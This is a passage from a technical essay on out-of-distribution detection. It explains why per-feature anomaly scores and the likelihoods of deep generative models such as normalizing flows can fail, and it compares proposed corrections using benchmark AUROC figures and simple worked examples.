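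Modelling whole rows does not guarantee a better result, either. Three detectors that do so had lower averages than ECOD, at 0.61 to 0.66. The average also hides large differences between tables:

| Table | ECOD | COPOD | LOF | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour cells (breastw) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Mammography | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Letter images (letter) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
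| Spoken vowels (vowels) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Diseased trees (Wilt) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On the letters and vowels, the per-feature detectors are close to chance while the flow does very well, which suggests that most of the evidence is in combinations of features. HBOS shows a similar pattern in the trials by Han and colleagues, scoring 0.60 on letters and 0.72 on vowels, compared with 0.86 and 0.97 for nearest neighbours.

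On Wilt, ECOD and COPOD score clearly below chance, so the diseased trees must tend to have less extreme values than the rest. Steinbuss and Böhm describe the diseased trees as very close to each other and to the normal rows. LOF reached only 0.51 when Han and colleagues trained it on data that included anomalies, but 0.90 when Kim and colleagues trained it on normal rows alone. ECOD scored 0.39 in both studies. Leaving anomalies out of the training data probably helped LOF, but it could not help ECOD, which ranks rows by how extreme their values are.

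### When single features are enough

Per-feature detectors do best when anomalies have extreme values in individual columns. The breast tumour table contains cell samples graded from 1 to 10 on nine features, with the malignant samples labelled as anomalies. Li and colleagues illustrate COPOD with a malignant sample that reached the 99th percentile for uniformity of cell size, size of single epithelial cells, and mitoses (cell divisions). A doctor can see which features raised the score and doesn't need a relation between them to explain it. Summing across features also helps COPOD here because the extreme values all lie in the same direction.

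Such anomalies seem to be common in benchmark tables. In the trials by Han and colleagues, HBOS, ECOD or COPOD ranked first or tied for first on 15 of the 47 tables. If all 14 detectors had been equally likely to rank first, these three would have done so on about 10. Across all 57 of their datasets, no unsupervised detector was significantly better than all the others. A good average on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find broken relations between features.

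Single-feature distributions are also much easier to estimate than joint ones. The breast tumour table has 683 rows, which is enough for nine histograms of ten bars each. A joint histogram of all nine features would have a billion cells, nearly all of them empty, so a detector that flagged every empty cell would also flag many normal samples. A model of whole rows has to estimate probabilities for those cells by generalising from the 683 rows.

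## Why deep generative models can rate unfamiliar images as likely

A deep generative model learns a probability distribution over whole inputs, so its likelihood, unlike scores built from separate features or counts, can reflect how all the parts of an input fit together. Yet in image tests, these models have often given higher likelihoods to a kind of image absent from their training data than to the kind they were trained on, a failure known as likelihood inversion.

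### The likelihood of a normalizing flow

Much of the research on inversion uses normalizing flows, the reversible networks from the previous section, because they give an exact likelihood. A flow $f$ turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers, $z = f(x)$. Training adjusts $f$ so that the numbers for training images look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. The log-likelihood is then

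$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is higher when the numbers are closer to the centre of the bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ spreads a small region of images over a large part of the bell curve, that region gets a large share of the total probability.

Researchers usually convert the result to bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. A compression program based on the model would need roughly this many bits per value to store the image.

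### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on the photographs in CIFAR-10. They then computed its likelihoods for SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The averages, in bits per dimension, were:

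| Test images | Flow trained on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 2.39 |
| SVHN house numbers | SVHN | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | 1.83 |
| MNIST digits | MNIST | 1.26 |

The flow trained on photographs encoded house numbers in about 1.1 fewer bits per dimension than new photographs. Each image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs. The original effect also appeared in two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it, and stopping the training early would not remove it either.

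Likelihood did far worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on the same pair of datasets, which means the house number had the higher likelihood in about 94% of comparisons. Newer flows have not solved the problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured 0.105 with a flow that transforms images continuously instead of in separate layers.

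### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, because it gave house numbers their advantage in Glow. But the inversion remained when they modified Glow to make the volume term the same for every image. They then used this simpler flow to work out when one set of images should be more likely than another.

Let $P$ be the distribution of training images and $Q$ that of the unfamiliar ones, and suppose both have the same average image $x_0$. Approximate $\log p(x)$ near $x_0$ by a quadratic function. The constant term cancels when we compare the two averages, and so does the linear term, because the means are equal. This leaves

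$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big\},$$

where $\nabla^2$ denotes the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-likelihood curves around $x_0$, and $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices of the images. For the modified Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues simplified the right side to a sum over the three colour channels:

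$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[\alpha_1^2(61.9-49.6) + \alpha_2^2(59.2-52.7) + \alpha_3^2(68.1-53.6)\big].$$

In each bracket, the first number is CIFAR-10's variance in that channel, summed over all pixel positions, and the second is SVHN's. The $\alpha$ values depend on the flow's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the bell curve. Squares cannot be negative and SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, so the formula predicts inversion whatever weights the flow has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues summed this up by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

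A simpler model shows why a modest difference in variance can have such a large effect. Suppose a model treats all $d$ values of an input as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar inputs have variance 0.8. Their average log-likelihood is $0.1d$ higher than that of training inputs, whose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. With 10 values, the AUROC is about 0.37. With 3,072 values, the gap is 307 and the standard deviation is only 39, so the AUROC is practically 0. Pixels in real images are far from independent, so the true effect is smaller. The comparison still fits Kim and colleagues' finding that inversion is rare in tables, which they attribute to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features.

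Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the prediction directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance. The likelihood of both the photographs and the house-number images rose.

However, the formula is a rough approximation. The two average images differ by up to 38 brightness levels out of 256 at some positions, and a quadratic function may fit poorly far from the average. The simplified formula also ignores relations between pixels. Shuffling the values at each pixel position independently across the house-number images would change neither the variances nor the prediction. But the shuffled images would look like coloured noise, and flows usually give noise very low likelihoods, so variance can be only part of the explanation.

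### Background statistics

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) argued that the likelihood mostly reflects background features that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. A model trained on clothing images had an AUROC of 0.09 against handwritten digits, which means it usually rated the digits as more likely than the clothes. Its likelihoods correlated at 0.85 with the share of completely black pixels in an image, and digits have more black background than clothes do.

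Their other example comes closer to counting components. They trained a neural network on short DNA sequences from bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on bacteria discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. Suppose a simpler model treats letters as independent, and G and C each make up 30% of the training letters, and A and T 20% each. Replacing an A with a G then multiplies the likelihood by 1.5, so a sequence of 250 letters with 150 Gs and Cs is about 25,000 times as likely as one with 125, whatever the order of the letters. This likelihood is a frequency-only score. The network that Ren and colleagues used reads letters in order and can learn much more, but its AUROC was only 0.63.

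Their remedy is to train a second model on inputs with typically 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values changed at random. This destroys most of the meaningful patterns but keeps the background statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, so anything both models capture equally well cancels out. The AUROC rose to 0.76 for bacteria, 0.99 for distinguishing clothes from digits and 0.93 for distinguishing photographs from house numbers.

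These results depend strongly on the model. Ren and colleagues used one that predicts an image pixel by pixel. When Morningstar and colleagues applied the method to Glow, the AUROC for house numbers stayed at 0.064. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.48 with Glow and 0.05 with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Random changes may not isolate the background in every type of model. Ren and colleagues also chose their settings using other unfamiliar images, which a deployed system may not have.

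### Image complexity

Black backgrounds are easy to compress, so the correlation that Ren and colleagues found could also reflect a more general tendency of models to give simple images higher likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on twelve datasets in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits, and random noise had the lowest. Likelihood had a correlation below −0.9 with compressed file size, so file size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as accurately as likelihood.

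The variance explanation is harder to apply to digits, because it assumes equal means and their black backgrounds are far from the average colour of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Yet their AUROC was 0.001, even lower than that of house numbers.

Serrà and colleagues also tried to vary complexity alone. They divided noise images into blocks, replaced each block with its average colour and found that the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. But averaging also pulls the values towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, so the experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and variance. The tests by Bomatter and colleagues on altered CIFAR-10 photographs help more, because the objects in the images stay the same. The AUROC of the likelihood was 0.19 for photographs with reduced contrast, 0.20 for blurred ones and 1.00 for photographs with added noise. The model tended to assign higher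 likelihoods to blurred photographs than to sharp ones, even though it was trained on sharp ones.

A strong correlation with file size is unsurprising, because a likelihood in bits is the length of a compressed description, and two good compression methods will usually agree on which images need few bits. The correlation suggests that a flow trained on photographs has largely become a general-purpose image compressor. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show a similar dependence on complexity, according to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023).

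The correction that Serrà and colleagues proposed is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's own description length:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high score means that an ordinary compressor does better on the image than the trained model does, relative to other images. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. But later tests found cases in which the correction made things worse:

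| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | With complexity correction | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.00 | 0.17 | Choi and colleagues |
| Continuous flow, CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.22 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Continuous flow, CelebA faces | SVHN | 0.18 | 0.08 | Bomatter and colleagues |

The correction is probably too large in the first two rows. If the compressed size grows faster with complexity than the model's description length does, subtracting the compressed size makes complicated images look familiar. This can't explain the third row, where the unfamiliar images are simple.

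### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Variance, background and complexity describe which images a flow prefers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flow to find out how the preference arises. Flows such as Glow consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

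$$y = (x_{\text{change}} + t)\cdot e^{s}.$$

A neural network computes $t$ and $s$ from the unchanged values. The volume term is the sum of all the $s$ values, so a large $s$ raises the likelihood. But a large $s$ also magnifies $x_{\text{change}} + t$ and can push the result far from the centre of the bell curve, which lowers the likelihood. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood overall only if $-t$ is a good prediction of the pixels the layer transforms.

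In a simplified picture, halving the typical prediction error lets the layer double $e^s$, which saves one bit per value. The 1.1-bit gap between photographs and house numbers is then about what we'd expect if the flow's errors were half as large on house numbers. This is plausible because images of house numbers have large areas of nearly uniform colour.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on clothing images and found that its layers predicted the pixels of handwritten digits equally well. When a layer transforms every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern, it can predict that a pixel surrounded by black pixels is black, a rule that works for almost any image.

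Kirichenko and colleagues then made each layer transform the whole top or bottom half of the image, so most pixels could no longer be predicted from their neighbours. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but later layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothes has no basis for predicting the top of a 7 from the bottom, so they concluded that the first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other half, where the next layer could use it.

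Two further results support this account. Restricting how much information the networks could pass through made digits less likely relative to clothes, so the design of the flow affects the inversion. A flow of the same kind could also separate two datasets when trained explicitly to give one a high likelihood and the other a low one. Ordinary training rewards high likelihood on training images, and only the requirement that total probability equal 1 penalizes high likelihood on other images.

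### Entropy and dimension

A formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022) shows how much of the gap comes from the images and how much from the model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restate it as

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \text{KL}(P\,\|\,p) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model $p$ fits a distribution. The formula follows because the average log-likelihood of any distribution is minus the sum of its entropy and its divergence from the model. Inversion happens when the left side is negative. If the model fits the training images well, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$ is small, and unfamiliar images get a higher average log-likelihood whenever their lower entropy outweighs the model's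 poor fit to them.

Suppose a model gives 99% of its probability to a million photographs, in equal shares, and 1% to a thousand images of house numbers, also in equal shares. Each house number image is then about ten times as likely as each photograph, even though house numbers as a group are very unlikely under the model.

We can roughly repeat this calculation for real images with the averages that Nalisnick and colleagues reported, using each dataset's bits per dimension under its own flow as an estimate of its entropy. When each dataset has its own flow, house numbers need 1.41 fewer bits per dimension than photographs. Encoding house numbers with the flow trained on photographs adds only 0.33 bits. The difference between these figures is the 1.1-bit gap between the two datasets under the photograph flow. Digits need 1.70 fewer bits than clothes when each has its own flow, and encoding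 digits with the flow trained on clothes adds 0.57 bits.

The penalty of 0.33 bits is small next to the difference in entropy, but it adds up to about 1,000 bits per image. Comparing the two flows would therefore usually identify a house number easily. A detector with only the flow trained on photographs can't make this comparison, and its designers may not know which second model they'll need.

The formula holds for any two distributions and any model for which the terms are finite, so it can't explain why the penalty is so small, the question Kirichenko and colleagues address. Entropy also differs from the complexity of a single image. A source that always produced the same detailed photograph would have zero entropy in the discrete sense, even if that photograph compressed to a large file.

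Kamkari and colleagues (2024) offered a geometric explanation based on local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which images near a given one can vary. As Bomatter and colleagues summarise it, unfamiliar images can lie in regions where the density is high but which are so thin that they contain almost no probability. A region with a thousand times the density of another but a millionth of its volume has a thousandth of its probability. Kamkari and colleagues therefore check both the likelihood and the dimension. According to Bomatter and colleagues, estimating the dimension takes too much computation for the largest modern flows. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) likewise distinguishes regions of high density from the regions where most of the probability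 lies.

### Two corrections from 2026

Kim and Yoon's correction follows from the entropy formula. If low entropy makes unfamiliar images too likely, adding noise to them should make them less likely. They first added noise only to house numbers, which requires already knowing which images are unfamiliar. A standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.5 brightness levels out of 256, was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. Noise that a person would hardly notice can therefore affect an image's likelihood more than whether it shows a house number or a frog.

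In practice, the method chooses the amount of noise separately for each image. It uses an image classifier already trained on ImageNet to convert the image into features, then finds the training image with the most similar features. It adds more noise when the similarity is lower. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

Bomatter and colleagues give up the likelihood altogether. Their flow converts an image into 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve if the image is familiar. They run two checks on these numbers. One compares their distribution with the bell curve, and the other looks for regular patterns in their order. An image's score is the more suspicious of the two results. Each method improved on the likelihood of its own flow:

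| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Kim and Yoon: likelihood | With added noise | Similarity alone | Bomatter and colleagues: likelihood | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.179 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.910 |

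Kim and Yoon's numbers are higher, but the flow contributes little to them. The similarity score did at least as well without the flow, and a version that discards the image and gives the flow only noise of the chosen strength reached 0.994 on house numbers. These results support the claim that entropy drives the likelihood, because changing the noise is enough to reverse the ranking, but they are much weaker evidence that the likelihood is useful for detection.

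Kim and Yoon also ran a test with artificially weak similarity scores. Their method scored about 0.8, and similarity alone scored 0.76. However, the training images in this test were house numbers, for which the plain likelihood already scored above 0.99.

The checks by Bomatter and colleagues need no outside classifier, but they still separate faces from CIFAR-10 images poorly, with an AUROC of 0.671. They also wrongly flag ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn those areas into normal-looking noise.

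### How far the analogy with counts goes

The total-variation bound on frequency-only scores also holds for a flow if we let $Z$ be the whole image. But hardly any image could be both a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, so the total-variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1, and the bound allows almost any AUROC. This means that neither Lee's original theorem nor the revised one can explain likelihood inversion.

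This failure also differs from the one on frequency-matched counterparts, where a score stays at chance (0.5). A result of 0.064 is far from chance and implies a distance of at least 0.64 between the two groups' likelihoods, so the likelihood clearly contains information about where an image came from. Reversing the score would detect house numbers, but it would also rate random noise as the most familiar kind of image.

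Upside-down photographs are a closer parallel to novel combinations. Turning a photograph upside down keeps its colours and leaves neighbouring pixels next to each other, but changes how the scene is arranged. In tests by Morningstar and colleagues, Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.505 for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs. Their method, which combines the likelihood with other measurements from the flow, reached 0.95 or more on house numbers but at most 0.53 on the upside-down photographs. The likelihood sometimes does respond to arrangement, as with a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, which scored 0.84 on upside-down digits.

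Likelihoods and frequency-only scores both reduce an input to a single number, and common low-level parts can dominate that number. Background statistics support this reading most directly, since the share of Gs and Cs in a DNA sequence comes from counting its parts. The work of Kirichenko and colleagues also supports it, although the common parts in their account are relations between neighbouring pixels, which are already small combinations. A flow learns combinations, but the ones that contribute most to its likelihood are nearly the same in all images.

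The evidence on complexity fits this reading but doesn't require it, because a compressed file's size depends on the image, not on how often its parts occurred in training. The variance analysis supports only half of it. That analysis adds up a separate contribution from each pixel, but it gives higher scores to values near the average, whether or not they are common. The entropy formula and the dimension-based account don't support it, since neither refers to parts or their frequencies.

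Likelihood can also produce something like the false alarms seen on rare inputs. Bomatter and colleagues displayed the images that the likelihood rated most suspicious, using CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar images. The displayed images were CIFAR-10 photographs. A legitimate image with a lot of fine detail can therefore get a worse score than a house number from SVHN.

One response is to use several likelihoods instead of a single overall one. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a type of model that also gives likelihoods for smaller groups of variables. They report that comparing these separately detects shifts better than the overall likelihood, although their test needs a batch of inputs. The second check by Bomatter and colleagues, which looks for patterns, similarly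 recovers lost information. It depends on the order of the numbers a flow produces, which doesn't affect the bell-curve term of the flow's log-likelihood because that term adds up one contribution per number.

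## What a perfect density model would still leave undecided

The likelihoods in the previous section came from trained models that fit their data imperfectly. Suppose instead that a detector has the exact density $p(x)$ of the training distribution. It still needs a rule for deciding from that density whether an input comes from a shifted distribution or is just rare.

### Density thresholds and typicality

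The simplest rule, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, flags an input if its density falls below a threshold. The designer sets the threshold so that, say, 95% of the training distribution lies above it. The rule therefore falsely flags the other 5%, which are the rare legitimate inputs. A perfect density model would still flag them because their density really is low.

The rule also never flags an input whose density is suspiciously high. In a standard bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it because the region near the centre has so little volume. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a similar case in a model of clothing images. An entirely black image had the highest density of all the inputs they tested, yet they never saw the model generate one.

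They therefore test whether the density is *typical*, meaning neither too low nor too high. A batch of $M$ inputs passes if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - H\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution itself. In practice they estimate $H$ from the training data. They choose $\epsilon$ by drawing many batches from held-out data, so that the test flags only about 1% of ordinary batches.

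With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches of two images and all batches of ten. On CIFAR-100, a closely related collection of photographs, it flagged only about 20% even with 150 images per batch. It failed completely with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. That model assigned CIFAR-10 images and faces almost the same distribution of likelihoods, and the CIFAR-10 images as a whole were slightly more typical than the held-out faces.

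### The same cubes measured in three ways

Both rules are based on the density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that a density depends partly on how we choose to describe an input.

Suppose a machine cuts cubes with edges up to 1 metre long, and the density of the edge length $x$ is $2x$. One inspector records the edge, another the area of a face, $x^2$, and a third the volume, $x^3$. Each record identifies the cube completely, but the densities differ. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of description, then

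$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads inputs out and rises where $f$ pushes them together. For the face area, $f'(x) = 2x$, so the density is 1 for every cube. For the volume, $f'(x) = 3x^2$, so the density is $2x/(3x^2) = 2/(3x)$.

| Measurement | Density of a cube with edge 0.2 | Density of a cube with edge 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Area of a face | 1.00 | 1.00 |
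| Volume | 3.33 | 0.74 |

If each inspector accepts the 95% of cubes with the highest density, the first flags cubes with edges under 0.22 metres and the third flags those with edges over 0.97 metres. The second has no basis for flagging any cube. A typicality test doesn't help the second inspector either, because every log-density is 0 and so is the entropy, which makes every cube perfectly typical. The machine is the same in all three cases, and so is the probability of any event. For example, the chance of an edge between 0.1 and 0.3 metres is 0.08, and so is the chance of a volume between 0.001 and 0.027 cubic metres.

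When an input has many values, the derivative becomes the Jacobian determinant, the stretching factor that also appears in a flow's volume term. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can then produce almost any ranking. Take a density that is positive throughout a convex region, and let $s(x)$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep all coordinates except the last, and replace that one by

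$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The stretching factor is $p/s$, so the new density is $p$ divided by $p/s$, which is $s$. A constant $s$ makes all densities equal, and an $s$ that falls as $p$ rises reverses the original ranking.

Even when the final distribution is fixed in advance, an invertible map can change which inputs land in high-density regions. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps any two chosen points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network to turn images into numbers that follow a bell curve therefore doesn't determine which images end up near the centre.

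Le Lan and Dinh largely accept the objection that nobody picks coordinates to fool a detector, but they also give an example in ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in their picture are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints a far smaller share for white, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd. However, the near-black pixels cover a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the white pixels do, so the two groups have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey.

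One remedy is to divide $p$ by a second density $q$ that describes the suspected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If a faulty machine cuts all edge lengths equally often, $p/q$ is 0.4 for a cube with edge 0.2, whichever inspector calculates it. The corrections by Ren and colleagues and by Serrà and colleagues use this kind of ratio. The designer has to guess what the anomalies look like, but a plain density threshold already relies on such a guess. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop interpreted the plain threshold as a threshold on a ratio in which $q$ is uniform.

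### Relabelling does not change a probability

The argument about coordinates applies only to continuous inputs. A pair of drug and diagnosis has a probability, not a density, and renaming the drugs or reordering the diagnoses doesn't change that probability. The objection therefore doesn't apply to counts of components or counts of combinations.

Even a perfect density model's probabilities depend on how finely we divide the categories. If a hospital splits a diagnosis found in 10% of its records into ten equally common subtypes, each subtype appears in only 1%, and a frequency-only score treats the same patients as rarer. Le Lan and Dinh point out that text has the same problem, because its probabilities depend on how a system splits it into tokens.

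Coordinates can't be the whole explanation of likelihood inversion, because it also happens in discrete models. PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, gives each exact image a probability, so there is no stretching factor. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) trained it on images of clothing, and its likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.097 for telling them from handwritten digits.

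### The case for blaming the model

Zhang and colleagues attribute inversion to estimation error. They find it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, and a threshold would catch them all. A change of coordinates would make no difference, because their density would still be zero.

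The error behind inversion can be too small to detect with the usual measures of fit. In the previous section's example of a million photographs and a thousand house numbers, the model assigned 1% of its probability to the house numbers, which made each house number more likely than any photograph. If all of that 1% should have gone to the photographs, this error lowers their average log-likelihood only from −13.816 to −13.826.

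Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of digits while raising that of clothing. The AUROC for telling the two apart rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1550 to −1562. A model of this design can therefore separate digits from clothing and still fit clothing almost as well, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found for flows. This is good evidence that ordinary training finds a poor solution when others fit about as well, though Zhang and colleagues needed examples of the digits to find the better one.

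The weak point is the assumption that familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, which Zhang and colleagues themselves call untestable. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even slight random noise to the images gives every possible image a positive density. Outside image benchmarks, familiar and unfamiliar inputs often clearly overlap. In the clinic example, the patient from the neighbouring practice had the same record as hundreds of earlier patients.

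When the two distributions overlap, the true density may not be the best one to use. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution and fitting a second, smaller Glow to 40,000 images drawn from it. The true density had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting celebrity faces, while the smaller model's had 0.98. They take such consequences as a reason to doubt that the standard image datasets overlap, but this is not a reason to doubt overlap in records where we can observe it.

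An exact density model shows that a novel combination reflects a shift if the old process could never have produced it (a structural zero), because the model gives it zero probability. If the old process could have produced the combination but happened not to (a sampling zero), the model gives it a small positive probability, like any other rare input.

### Every score has shifts it cannot detect

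Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score works against every shift. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $\phi$ any score, even one that uses exact knowledge of $P$. If different inputs share the same score with positive probability under $P$, then for some distributions $Q \neq P$ the detector flags shifted and ordinary inputs at the same rate at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

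We can construct such a $Q$ by grouping the inputs by score and redistributing probability within each group while keeping the group's total fixed. The scores then have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, which is the zero-distance case of the total-variation bound.

For the one hundred pairs from the first section, a perfect model gives $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ a probability of 0.49 each and $(a_3,b_3)$ a probability of 0.02. Suppose a new process stops producing $(a_2,b_2)$ and produces $(a_1,b_1)$ 98% of the time. As before, 98% of inputs have a likelihood of 0.49, so likelihood distinguishes the new process from the old one no better than chance. Typicality fails too, since it depends only on the likelihood.

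In the theorem, the shift is chosen after the score is fixed, so a different score could still detect that shift. In this example, a score of 1 for $(a_1,b_1)$ and 0 for everything else would have an AUROC of 0.745. Giving every input a different score breaks the theorem's assumption but doesn't help much. Suppose ordinary inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and we use each number as its own score. If the shifted inputs are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the AUROC is still 0.5.

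Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which shifts matter, and they criticise typicality for hiding this choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we toss it 100 times. A run of 100 heads is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet the typical set leaves out the run of 100 heads and includes the sequences with 75. Replacing one of those sequences with the run of 100 heads would give a set of the same size with slightly more probability. We'd probably still find 100 heads suspicious because we can easily imagine a coin that always lands heads, but that is an assumption about the alternative, which we can't get from the density of the 75% coin.

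### Whether an input is unusual and whether it is shifted

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the missing assumption explicit with Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is shifted and these have density $q$, the odds that an input is shifted are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

A perfect density model supplies only $p(x)$. In one example, both kinds of input follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on 0 for ordinary inputs and on 2 for shifted ones. Scoring inputs by the true density flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values gives 0.921, the best possible. A model that wrongly centred the ordinary inputs far to the left of 0 would therefore detect the shift better than the correct model.

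Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors that rely on classifiers. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others use the classifier's uncertainty about which class to choose. The paper argues that neither quantity measures whether the input came from another distribution. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested whether distance in its features could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since training had not required the classifier to tell them apart. A calculation on the features can't recover a difference they don't contain, just as a calculation on counts can't recover which components occurred together.

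The opposite error occurs with ambiguous images. A photograph from the training distribution can leave a classifier unsure which label to choose if it shows several objects. When Li and colleagues used such photographs as the reference inputs, uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

They make a related point about uncertainty over a model's own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate and disappears with unlimited data, but shifted inputs can still arrive. The same applies to the entity variances in Lee's original score. More triples about Marie Curie may reduce the uncertainty in her embedding, but they don't make every new claim about her familiar.

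A score that correctly detects a change in the inputs may still not show what kind of change it was. Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, found that standard scores separated new classes from unaltered photographs of known ones with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00. When the photographs of known classes had altered colours and lighting, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.57.

### Learning a detector from ordinary data alone

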